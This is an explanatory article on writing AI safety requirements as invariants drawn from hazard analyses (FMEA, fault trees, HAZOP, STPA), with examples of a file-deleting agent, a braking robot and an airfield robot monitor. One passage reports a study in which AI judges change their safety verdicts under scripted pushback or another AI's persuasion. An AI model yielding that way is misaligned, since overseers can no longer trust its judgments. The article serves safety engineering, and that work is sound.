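# Stating AI safety requirements as invariants derived from failure modes

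## What an invariant is and how it differs from a verdict

An invariant is a condition that must be true in every state a system can reach. Engineers use invariants to specify and check software, trains and aircraft. Researchers and developers have begun to write safety requirements for AI systems as sets of invariants, each of which excludes one way the system could fail (a failure mode) or one situation that could lead to harm (a hazard). More commonly, they ask a human reviewer or another AI model for a verdict, which is a single overall judgment such as "safe" or "unsafe".

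Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, give an example small enough to judge both ways. A user asks an AI agent, a system built on a language model that acts through software tools, to book a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the trip is by air, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. A model that has to sum up this run in one word may well answer "safe", since nearly everything is in order. The alternative is to check separate conditions against the log:

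- The total cost is within the budget. 750 ≤ 800, so this is true.
- If there is a flight, check-in does not come before arrival. 15 March is earlier than 16 March, so this is false.
- The hotel is in the city where the flight lands. This is true. (Zhou and colleagues use only the cost and the dates; this condition is an addition of the same kind.)

Any of the three conditions can fail while the others hold. A program can compute a verdict from them, by calling the run unsafe if any condition is false, but nobody can recover the conditions from the verdict. Writing the conditions down also exposes mistakes in them. The user wanted a hotel booking that starts *on* the day of arrival, but the date condition only forbids an earlier start, so a booking from 19 March would pass.

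### States, traces and kinds of requirement

A state is a snapshot of everything about a system that bears on the requirement. For the booking agent, it might consist of the bookings so far and the money spent. A trace is the sequence of states that one run produces. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a trace as an infinite sequence, with the last state repeated forever if the run stops, and a property as a set of traces. A system has the property when every trace it can produce is in the set.

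Temporal logic is a formal language for such properties. The operator □ means "always", so □(spent ≤ 800) means that at every point of the run the agent has spent at most $800. The operator ◇ means "eventually", so ◇(itinerary sent) means that at some point the user gets an itinerary. An invariant has the form □Φ, where Φ is a condition on one state at a time. According to *Safety and Liveness Properties*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, Φ must hold in all initial states, and every transition among the reachable states must keep it true.

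Invariants belong to a wider class, the safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. In Alpern and Schneider's formal definition, if a trace σ violates a safety property P, then σ has a finite prefix with no continuation in P. *Safety and Liveness Properties*, Wayne's introduction for programmers, lists some safety properties that are not invariants. One is that a traffic light must not go straight from green to red, which is a condition on pairs of states. Another is that each client must receive a message at most once, which two states twenty steps apart can violate. Because invariants are much easier to check, the usual remedy is to add a record of the past to the state. If the state includes a history of deliveries, "no message appears twice in the history" is an ordinary invariant.

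A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite run has some continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite run can show a violation. For example, ◇(itinerary sent) is a liveness property because the itinerary could still be sent, however long the user has waited. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property. Once ten minutes have passed without the itinerary, no continuation can satisfy "The itinerary arrives within ten minutes."

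Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Writing only the safety half can leave out the task itself, since an agent that books nothing satisfies the three conditions on the Paris trip. Some requirements fall outside this scheme, such as Wayne's example that a computer's "off" state should stay reachable whatever the machine is doing. Reachability depends on what could happen next, which a single trace doesn't record.

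### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot rolls towards a wall. Its speed is v, its distance from the wall is d, and its brakes can slow it by b = 1 m/s². The requirement is d > 0. If the robot is 1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, it meets the requirement, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall after about 0.6 seconds, still moving at 1.4 m/s. So d > 0 can be true now and false a moment later, whatever the controller does in between.

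The robot takes v/b seconds to brake from speed v to a standstill and covers ∫(v − bt) dt = v²/2b in that time, which is 2 m at 2 m/s. The condition to use instead is therefore d ≥ v²/2b, which full braking preserves. While the robot brakes, d and v²/2b both shrink at the rate v, so the difference between them stays the same. A robot that starts braking 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s has slowed to 1 m/s after one second, when it has 0.5 m left and needs 0.5 m to stop. It comes to rest just touching the wall. If touching counts as a collision, the condition can be the strict inequality d > v²/2b, which braking preserves for the same reason.

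A condition like this is an inductive invariant. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, work through the same problem with a car and a stop sign, as a tutorial for a theorem prover that handles software and physical motion together. To prove a requirement about a loop that runs for ever, they look for a condition J that passes three tests:

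1. J is true at the start.
2. From any state in which J is true, one pass through the loop leads to a state in which J is true.
3. J implies the requirement.

The approach is still the standard one; *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) uses the same three tests for systems of this kind.

Because of the second test, proofs often need a stronger condition than the one people care about. A well-driven robot is never 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, so d > 0 may be true in every state it reaches. If so, d > 0 is an invariant, but it is not inductive. A proof by induction cannot assume which states are reachable, since that is what is in question. It has to start from *any* state that satisfies the condition, including those where the robot cannot stop in time. Strengthening the condition to d ≥ v²/2b excludes those states.

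Real controllers also react late. If the robot reads its sensors every half second, it may travel for half a second before it can brake. At a constant 2 m/s this adds 1 m, and it needs 3 m in total. If it might be accelerating at 1 m/s² during that time it needs 4.25 m, because it covers 1.125 m and then has to stop from 2.5 m/s. For a delay ε and an acceleration A, the distance is

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

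The extra term grows with speed, so no constant margin is large enough, as Quesel and colleagues warn. The invariant does not change. The margin goes into the controller's rule for when it may accelerate. In the train model from *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the train may speed up only if it could still stop in time after the longest possible delay.

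### Proof, search and monitoring

A proof covers every run of a model, with any number of states and with symbols in place of particular speeds and braking rates. Proving a property takes skill, since no tool can settle all such questions automatically, and the result is a fact only about the model. Quesel and colleagues illustrate the risk with a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed. In their faulty model, the equations of motion apply only below that speed. The proof succeeds, but it would also succeed for a controller that always accelerates, because the model assumes that speeding cannot happen. For AI agents, the corresponding assumptions are harder to check than the laws of motion. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns proofs about an agent's tool calls, must assume that the recorded state continues to describe the world throughout the run, and that complying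 with the contract in such a state is enough for safety in the world.

Model checking replaces the human prover with an automatic search through the states or traces of a model. When the search finds a violation, it returns the trace that leads there, which is often the most useful result for an engineer. Checking an invariant can take little computation even when there are infinitely many traces. For example, a counter that goes up or down by one, modulo three, has infinitely many possible histories but only three values to check. The model must be small enough to search. The search always finishes for systems whose only continuous quantities are clocks, but it may not finish for systems with more complex physics. Some tools therefore stop at a time horizon, so they can miss violations that occur later. Others approximate the system's motion and may report violations that the real system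 could not produce.

A runtime monitor watches the actual system and reports or prevents violations. It needs no model of the AI inside, but *Bounded Loops* (2026), discussing checks on agents, notes that a monitor decides only about the run it observes, not about all runs. It also needs accurate and timely readings, and it can prevent a violation only if a safe action is still available. A monitor that checks whether d > 0 will report the crash only as it happens. Feng and colleagues instead take their monitor from the proof, which shows that the rule about when the train may speed up is sufficient. The monitor applies this rule to a learned controller, and the brakes override the controller whenever it tries to accelerate without enough room.

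Monitoring affects how people write the conditions. A promise about all executions cannot be tested at any single moment. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system that validates AI-written workflows, therefore restates its promises as seven conditions that a gate checks before each change takes effect. Tests can then falsify these conditions, and evaluators can count the violations.

### What changes when conditions replace a verdict

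The clearest advantage of an invariant is that a violation shows where the error is. In the Paris example, the failed condition identifies the hotel booking and its date, so a developer can trace the fault to the part of the software that chose that date. Some evidence suggests that AI agents benefit too. When Zhou and colleagues fed violations of the written conditions back to agents, the agents' accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds, while feedback from ordinary AI judges brought no improvement or made accuracy worse. Their method also beat AI judges at detecting bad runs, by 16.6% on average. However, the reference labels came from a panel of three AI models, one of which also served as the judge in the main comparison, so these figures measure agreement with the panel's verdicts.

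Another gain is stability. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how stable AI judges' verdicts are. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google judged items from six datasets, three about safety and the rest about toxic language, AI-written text and political answers. There were 14 tasks, half with a two-way label and half with a five-point scale. The researchers recorded each judge's first verdict without any pressure, then counted how often it changed. Asking again without new information, for example by repeating the question or swapping the order of two arguments, changed 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted pushback changed 25–71%, and another AI model that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62–91%.

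The range for scripted pushback matches the study's task-by-task results for its most effective script, a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagree, applied to binary labels. Milder scripts on the five-point scale changed as few as 2% of verdicts. On the three safety datasets, the made-up claim flipped 29–44% of binary labels, and the AI persuader flipped 70–79%. Where correct answers existed, 56–63% of the changes under scripts and 70% of those under the persuader moved away from the correct answer.

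The researchers deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the persuader did as well as before. The researchers did not test human judges, so we can't tell from this study whether people would hold firmer. Most AI judges today answer a single question with no one arguing back, and for them the relevant figure is 2–9%. The larger figures matter if the party being judged can talk to the judge, for instance in an automated appeal.

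Whether 750 is at most 800 is not open to argument. Some judgment remains, though, because Zhou and colleagues use a language model to extract facts that a program cannot read off the log. If the model gets a fact wrong, the proof will be valid but rest on a false premise.

Invariants do not cover harms that nobody listed. A reviewer who reads the whole log may notice that the agent also emailed the user's passport number to the hotel, but three conditions about cost, dates and city will not catch it. Aviation history suggests that this is the more serious weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software against its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to the requirements or to the analysis of hazards and surroundings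 behind them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, where the safety analysis had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. If an industry with decades of experience still has gaps in its requirements, the first lists of conditions for AI systems are likely to have large ones.

Absolute conditions also leave out degrees of risk. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes a hazard, which is a condition that can result in harm, from a risk, which also includes the harm's severity and likelihood. In one example, a language model writes text that is biased against some groups, with "critical" severity and a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. An invariant includes neither severity nor likelihood, so overspending by $1 violates a budget condition just as overspending by $10,000 does.

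An invariant can express some of this as thresholds. Khlaaf's sample requirement for a self-driving car forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s², so the car may mildly inconvenience others but may not make them swerve violently. An invariant can also include probability. Feng and colleagues treat a train's true response to its controls as unknown, estimate it from noisy measurements during the journey, and obtain a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists developing a language for both absolute and statistical definitions of safety as an open research problem.

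Careful safety work still uses verdicts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The top-level claim is often what the paper calls an absolute safety claim, for example that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved offices. The paper treats this claim as a placeholder for more specific subclaims. Many subclaims have the form of an invariant, such as that the system cannot connect to outside databases. The safety case then has to show that the subclaims together are enough to support the top-level claim. This is the completeness question raised earlier, and the argument linking the subclaims to the top-level claim is where it must be answered.

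### Why the conditions cover the whole system

The quantities in d ≥ v²/2b are a distance, a speed and the strength of the brakes, and none of them belongs to the AI model that steers the robot. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is true of safety in general, because the hazards are in the environment and not in the mechanism. They point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

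*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) contrasts "safe AI" with "safe use of AI". Safe AI means trying to make the model itself trustworthy, mostly through training. Safe use means treating the model as an untrusted black box and putting checks around it, preferably ones whose workings engineers fully understand. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that developers lean towards safe AI as more of a system consists of AI, and they think this is backwards. A check outside the model can provide strong assurance, but training cannot, because there are huge numbers of individually rare defects and training suppresses bad outputs imperfectly. In the train example, the proof covers the rule and the physics and makes no assumption about the learned controller, so the operator can retrain the controller without redoing the proof.

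In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) take the same position on AI agents. They argue that we should apply the labels "safe" and "unsafe" to a run together with checkable evidence about it, not to a model. They counted paper titles at three large machine-learning conferences and found 8 to 12 times as many on safety in training as on safety in deployment. The count shows where researchers have put their effort, but it doesn't measure which effort works better.

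The case for outside checks is strongest where a few measurements are enough, as in keeping a robot from hitting a wall. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the case is weaker for general-purpose agents that write software or handle correspondence. Correct behaviour in these tasks is hard to specify or check, and the check may itself need AI. The quality of the model matters even with a perfect guard, because if the model keeps proposing forbidden actions, the guard will keep blocking them and the system will be safe but get nothing done.

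Because the conditions apply to the whole system, whoever writes them must know how the model will be used. The maker of a general-purpose model usually does not know whether it will steer a robot, book hotels or summarise documents, and so cannot list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby leave writing the conditions to the developers of each application, who know what surrounds the model and what it could damage.

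## Turning a list of failures into conditions

Engineers have several established methods for working out what could go wrong with a system, and each can produce a set of conditions. The methods are easiest to compare on one small example. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that clears old files off a shared drive. The agent uses a search tool to look up when somebody last opened each file. It proposes a list of files to delete, an employee approves the list, and the agent then calls a delete tool for each file. A separate backup job copies the drive every night. The company's main worry is that somebody will permanently lose work they need.

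### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the system one component at a time. They list the ways in which each component can fail, what would follow, and what control would prevent or limit the damage. Four rows for the file agent might be:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Returns an out-of-date "last opened" date | Agent proposes a file in daily use | Delete tool reads the date again before deleting |
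| Language model | Writes the wrong file path | A file that nobody approved disappears | Delete tool compares each call with the approved list |
| Delete tool | Deletes a file but reports an error | Agent tries again and deletes a new file with the same name | Delete tool uses permanent file IDs, not names |
| Backup job | Stops without an alert | Deletions become permanent | Delete tool looks for a copy first |

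The conditions come from the last column. For example, the row about the wrong path gives □(deleted ⊆ approved), which means that at all times, every deleted file is in the approved set.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) provides an FMEA for AI systems in general, with extra columns for causes and warning signs. Under "unsafe actions", the causes include excess permissions and a mistaken target, and one warning sign is an attempted destructive call. The controls include least privilege (giving the agent only the permissions its task needs) and an independent gate in front of each action. These controls still have to be turned into conditions. For example, if an agent has a delete tool, "least privilege" becomes checkable only when somebody lists the folders in which that tool may act.

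FMEA also treats failures one at a time, so the table doesn't show which combinations are dangerous. A wrong path does little harm if the backup is good, and a failed backup does no harm if nobody deletes anything.

### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, analysts start from the unwanted event and work back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. For the file agent, the unwanted event is the permanent loss of needed work, and the causes might be:

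- A: the agent proposes a file that somebody needs.
- B: the employee approves the list without noticing.
- C: the delete tool removes a needed file that is not on the list.
- D: the backup job skipped the file.
- E: somebody changed the file after the last backup.

The file has to disappear from the drive, which takes either A and B together or C alone. Its latest version also has to be missing from the backup, which takes D or E. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", this is

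loss = ((A ∧ B) ∨ C) ∧ (D ∨ E).

Multiplying out the brackets gives the tree's four minimal cut sets: ABD, ABE, CD and CE. Each is enough to cause the loss, but stops being enough if we remove any one of its events. Each becomes a condition. For example, CD becomes □¬(C ∧ D), where ¬ means "not". Because the events happen at different times, the state has to include a record of them. If the tree is right, the four conditions together are equivalent to the requirement that nobody permanently loses needed work.

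The company doesn't have to enforce all four separately. Ruling out D and E prevents every combination, and so does ruling out A and C, or B and C. But A depends on a language model's judgment and B depends on an employee's attention at the end of a long list, while a program can check D and E by looking in the backup. So the condition to enforce is that the delete tool deletes a file only if the backup holds its latest version.

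Analysts can also attach probabilities to a fault tree. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on FMEA and other methods that do not produce a number.

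The main difficulty for AI systems is that causes may not be independent. If the agent proposes a needed file in 1 list out of 100, and the employee misses it 1 time in 10, A and B seem to coincide once in 1,000 lists. If the company replaces the employee with a second copy of the same model, that copy may overlook the same files, which could bring the rate close to 1 in 100. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents that shared a model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates gave the wrong answer. A condition on the backup avoids this calculation, if the check itself works.

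### HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each function of the system and applies a fixed set of guide words to it, to find ways in which it could depart from what the designers intended. For the function "delete the approved files", four guide words might give:

- "No": the tool deletes nothing. The drive fills up, which is a nuisance but not a danger.
- "More": the employee approves a folder, and the tool follows a shortcut inside it and deletes files elsewhere. The condition is that the employee sees every file the tool will delete, and the tool deletes no others.
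- "Late": the tool acts three weeks after the approval, when somebody has started using one of the files again. The condition is that at most 24 hours pass between approval and deletion, and that nobody opens the file in between.
- "Other than": the tool deletes a different file that has taken the same name. The condition is that the file's ID matches the approved one.

Neither the FMEA table nor the fault tree included the "late" case, in which an approval was right when the employee gave it but wrong by the time the tool acted. Engineers have also used HAZOP-UML, a variant that applies guide words to software design diagrams, to analyse an airfield robot.

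Hassanpour's master's thesis, *Using Safety Analysis Techniques to Derive Safety Properties for Formal Verification* (2022), turns this kind of analysis into properties that a model checker can check. The failure types come from guide words and cover outputs that are early, late, missing, unrequested or wrong. For each component, Hassanpour writes rules about how failures pass through it. For example, if the controller of a train door misses the signal that the train is leaving, it will not send the signal that locks the door. Each rule becomes a contract that the output will be free of the failure as long as the input is. Each contract then becomes an assertion about variables in a model of the system, and a model checker searches for violations.

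Hassanpour tried this on the train door and on a crossing with two traffic lights, and the checker found no violations in either model. Hassanpour then sent the crossing's start signal a second time, and an assertion failed if the signal came before 25 time units had passed. The safety analysis had established only that a start signal at the wrong time was dangerous, while the search found the 25-unit threshold.

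The printed assertions also show how translation can change a requirement. The train door's contract requires the controller to send the lock signal if the leaving signal arrives. The assertion is the converse, that the controller never sends the lock signal without the leaving signal. A train that leaves with its door unlocked satisfies this assertion. At the crossing, the assertion that the lights are never both green refers to each light's initial setting, not its current colour. Both assertions passed. A simple precaution is to test every condition on a state that should violate it, such as a train leaving with its door unlocked.

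### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if no part is broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide, sets out four steps: define losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them.

In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Analysts invert the hazard to get a constraint. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives the example of a chemical plant. The loss is death, illness or injury from toxic chemicals, the hazard is an uncontrolled release, and the constraint is that the plant must not release toxic chemicals.

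For the file agent, the loss is that an employee permanently loses needed work. The hazard is that a recently deleted file has no up-to-date copy, and the constraint is that every recently deleted file must have one. Neither the hazard nor the constraint mentions whether anybody needs the file, because that depends on the agent's surroundings, and the analyst assumes the worst about those. This is useful because a program can check for a copy but can't determine what people will need.

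Analysts often add a second-level constraint, which specifies what must happen if the hazard arises anyway. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) does this for a delivery drone. The drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and if it comes closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision. The file agent's second-level constraint could be that if a recently deleted file has no up-to-date copy, the drive must detect this within a minute and stop overwriting the space the file occupied, so that a technician can still recover it. If H is the hazard and R is the response, the two constraints are □¬H and □(H → R within one minute). The first logically implies the second, which is there to limit the damage if the first fails.

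The control structure shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback they receive. Here the employee controls the agent, the agent controls the delete tool, and the delete tool changes the drive. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes each controller as using feedback and other information to build a model of what it controls, then acting on that model. The model can be wrong even if the controller works properly.

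The analyst then goes through every command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, supplies a sentence template for each, such as "Controller X shall not provide command Y when E". Applied to the agent's command to delete a file, they give:

| Way of being unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A customer's file stays on the drive after the law requires its deletion | The agent shall order the deletion when the legal date arrives |
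| Given | The backup has no up-to-date copy | The agent shall not order a deletion when there is no up-to-date copy |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent acts on a three-week-old approval | The agent shall order the deletion within 24 hours of approval or not at all |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent keeps deleting after the employee presses "stop" | The agent shall stop deleting within 1 second of the stop command |

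Two of these constraints can conflict. If the backup is down on the day the law requires a deletion, the agent must both delete the file and keep it. Each constraint looks reasonable on its own, so somebody has to compare them and decide which takes priority.

The last step is to find out why an unsafe command might occur. Suppose the backup job is designed to skip any file that is open in another program and still report "completed". The agent reads "completed", concludes that a copy of the file exists, and orders the file's deletion. This scenario leads to another constraint, that the delete tool must look for the file in the backup and must not rely on the job's status report.

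Researchers have also applied STPA to an AI assistant that handles a calendar, and to the possibility that people lose control of a frontier model.

### Making a condition checkable

A first draft of a constraint might be "The agent should not delete important files without adequate backup." Nobody can test this, because it doesn't define "important" or "adequate". The rules for an STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) would exclude it. They require every constraint to contain a measurable or testable condition and identify the controller responsible for it. The tool must also suggest a way to verify each constraint, by test, inspection, analysis or demonstration.

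For the file agent, the variables can be two checksums, one for the file on the drive and one for the copy in the backup. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, and if two checksums match, the files are almost certainly identical. The constraint becomes:

*The delete tool shall delete a file only if, within the previous 5 seconds, it has found a copy in the backup with the same checksum.*

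To verify this, a tester can edit a file just after a backup, order its deletion, and see whether the tool refuses. Writing down the time limit also shows that somebody could save a new version during those 5 seconds, and the tool would delete it. The tool can prevent this by locking the file before the check and keeping it locked until the deletion.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) does the same for a self-driving car. "Detect pedestrians reliably" is too vague to check, so the paper instead requires the vision system's confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 m away. It reuses a sentence template, "if C holds, then R must hold within time t", which a program can convert into a runtime monitor.

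They tested a related rule in a driving simulator. The vision system's confidence had to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames while a pedestrian was within 30 m. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the vision system failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of them. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes. In the two failures it missed, the vision system classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, which no rule covered.

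A precise condition can still refer to something that the responsible component cannot observe. For example, Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the system must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. The true identity of each object is available in a simulator but not to a car on the road, so an on-board monitor could not evaluate the rule.

Tetteh and colleagues' software flags words such as "adequate" and "timely" as errors, but it cannot check whether a threshold is right. A requirement to warn the driver within 200 milliseconds passes even if the driver needs the warning sooner.

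### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis takes experts a long time, and few developers do it outside industries such as aviation. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that language models could make it routine. With help from GPT-4o, they analysed an app that recommends hiking trails and identified 20 groups of people with a stake in it, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. They then merged the hazards into 50 with human supervision. Going from losses to hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

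Some of the results are useful, such as that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions or in ecologically sensitive areas. Others are not hazards in the STPA sense. For example, one of the 50 is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring its performance. This is a missing control, and inverting it gives a design feature ("the system must have a dashboard") that the company could build without preventing any harm. Hong and colleagues present a worked example but do not compare the list with one from safety engineers, so the example shows that the method takes little effort but not how well it works.

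Tetteh and colleagues give the language model less freedom. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. An ordinary program then creates an entry for every combination of a controller, one of its commands and one of the four ways a command can be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip a category. The program also creates a constraint entry for every unsafe action.

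Five models analysed an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system in this way. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. Since the program makes four entries for each command, the difference comes mainly from how many commands the models listed. The forced entries cover the whole control structure, but the structure itself may be incomplete. If a model leaves the backup job out of its description of the file agent, the program creates no entries for that job and doesn't report the omission.

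The tool's 21 rules did improve behaviour. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or overconfident conclusions, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 without the rules, 1.85 with them, and 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers wrote the scoring criteria themselves, and no practising safety engineers have scored the responses or the analyses. The models in the five-way comparison are also well behind today's best models, which may produce fuller lists.

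### Trained policies

STPA needs a list of commands, and some AI systems don't have one. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to turn sensor readings directly into actions, and no identifiable part of the network issues a command such as "avoid the tree". Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the drone's mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They treat the behaviour in each phase as the control action, which can be missing, unnecessary, too late or too weak. They then look for loss scenarios by experiment, adding wind or more obstacles to the drone simulation.

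In their tests of flying past a single tree, the drone succeeded in every flight in calm air and in wind of 2.25 m/s. Its success rate was 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees in calm air, the success rate was 90%. The researchers conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in training. The wind limit is easy to turn into a condition because an operator can measure the wind before takeoff.

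Their own constraints do not support this conclusion. Even in calm air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m, but it counted as successful because it did not crash. The sample is also small. One failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 25%. The researchers added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for later work.

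### Harm without a failure

The main objection to starting from a list of failures is that some accidents happen while every part works as its designers intended. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) says that looking only at failure modes has well-known blind spots. Older methods assume that a root cause sets off a chain of events, but real systems also have feedback loops and indirect causes.

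One of Thomas's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs unfolded during the descent, as planned, and the sensors in its feet detected the vibration, as their specification allowed. The software most likely treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Pan and colleagues describe an AI version in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The backup job that skips open files and reports "completed" is another such case, and the FMEA table has no row for it.

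The objection is strongest against FMEA, where every row begins with a failing component. A fault tree can include normal events if the analyst thinks of them. For example, event E in the file agent's tree is somebody editing a file. Hassanpour's method has the same weakness as FMEA because its rules describe one component at a time. The thesis lists as a limitation that the method may miss the most interesting properties, those that relate different components.

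The systems-theoretic reply is to constrain the state of the whole system, regardless of what caused that state. A delete tool that requires an up-to-date copy before every deletion will refuse to act whether the backup job crashed, skipped the file or never ran, even if the analyst thought of none of these causes. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The check prevents permanent loss even when an agent often proposes the wrong files, and a flawless agent can still cause such a loss without it. This is a good reason to derive conditions from hazards first, then use the list of failures to find how the system might violate them.

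The reply still depends on somebody naming the loss. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the designers could have written constraints to prevent this if their model of the process had included what a false accusation does to a family. That is probably true, but STPA would not have made them include it. An analyst who regards undetected fraud as the only loss can complete every step of STPA without writing a constraint about false accusations.

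Gradual harms are also hard to express as forbidden states. In another of Dobbe's examples, police use a model to decide where to patrol. They make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and these arrests become training data for the next model. No single patrol or arrest has to violate a condition for this to happen. An invariant would have to limit some measure of the difference between neighbourhoods over time, and people disagree about which measure and limit to use.

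None of the four methods can prove that a list of failures is complete, because each covers only what the analysts put in. A fault tree's cut sets cover every combination of the events in the tree, and guide words cover every function the team wrote down. To prove that nothing is missing, analysts would need a formal description of every way the system could cause harm, which is what they set out to produce in the first place. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare cases, and Tetteh and colleagues require their tool to state that its analysis is not exhaustive.

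Analysts can at least estimate how many hazards they have missed by comparing independent lists, as biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two surveys. Suppose two teams analyse the file agent separately and find 40 and 50 hazards, with 25 in common. The first team found half of the second team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 80 in total, and about 15 of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are harder to spot than others and both teams are likely to miss the same ones.

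## An airfield robot: from a hazard table to a safety monitor

The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends that airports measure the brightness of their runway lights every month. If the lights fail the test, no aircraft may use the airfield. People usually take the measurements between 1 and 4 a.m., and looking at bright lamps in the dark can strain their eyes. The French company Sterela has developed a prototype robot for the job, a four-wheeled platform with a light sensor that sticks out to one side. The sensor passes 15–20 cm above the lamps at up to 1.4 m/s. An operator at the end of the runway follows the mission on a tablet but cannot see the robot.

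Masson's doctoral thesis, *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019), works out the rules for a safety monitor on this robot. The monitor is independent of the main control software, reads a few measurements, and intervenes when the robot gets close to a dangerous state. The thesis uses SMOF (Safety MOnitoring Framework), a method from LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. Machin, Guiochet and colleagues first applied it to a factory robot in *SMOF* (2018). According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers typically write a monitor's rules ad hoc, and existing monitors have few ways to intervene beyond cutting the power permanently. SMOF instead computes the rules from a hazard analysis.

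### From 1,623 deviations to four invariants

The hazard analysis uses HAZOP-UML, the variant of HAZOP for diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software and systems. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, explains it with a robotic walking frame for elderly patients. The description of one task, helping a patient stand up, contains nine conditions, such as "The robot is in front of the patient". Analysts apply six guide words to each condition, which gives 54 deviations to consider. For example, "no" applied to that condition means the frame is not in front of the patient, who may fall when trying to stand up. Analysts also apply guide words to the messages between the person and the robot.

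The diagrams for Sterela's robot contained 24 conditions and 47 messages, which led to 1,623 deviations. The analysts interpreted 226 of them and gave 97 a severity above zero. Three of the rows that they rated as highly severe were, in shortened form:

| Step | Guide word | What could happen | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator loads the map | Other than | The map is wrong, and the robot drives through a prohibited zone | Mark the zones so that the robot can detect them without the map, and monitor its distance from them |
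| Robot drives to runway 1 | Other than | It goes to a runway that is open for landing | The control tower approves the mission, and the operator checks which runway the robot is on |
| Robot follows the line of lights | No | It leaves the line and hits a lamp | Add collision avoidance |

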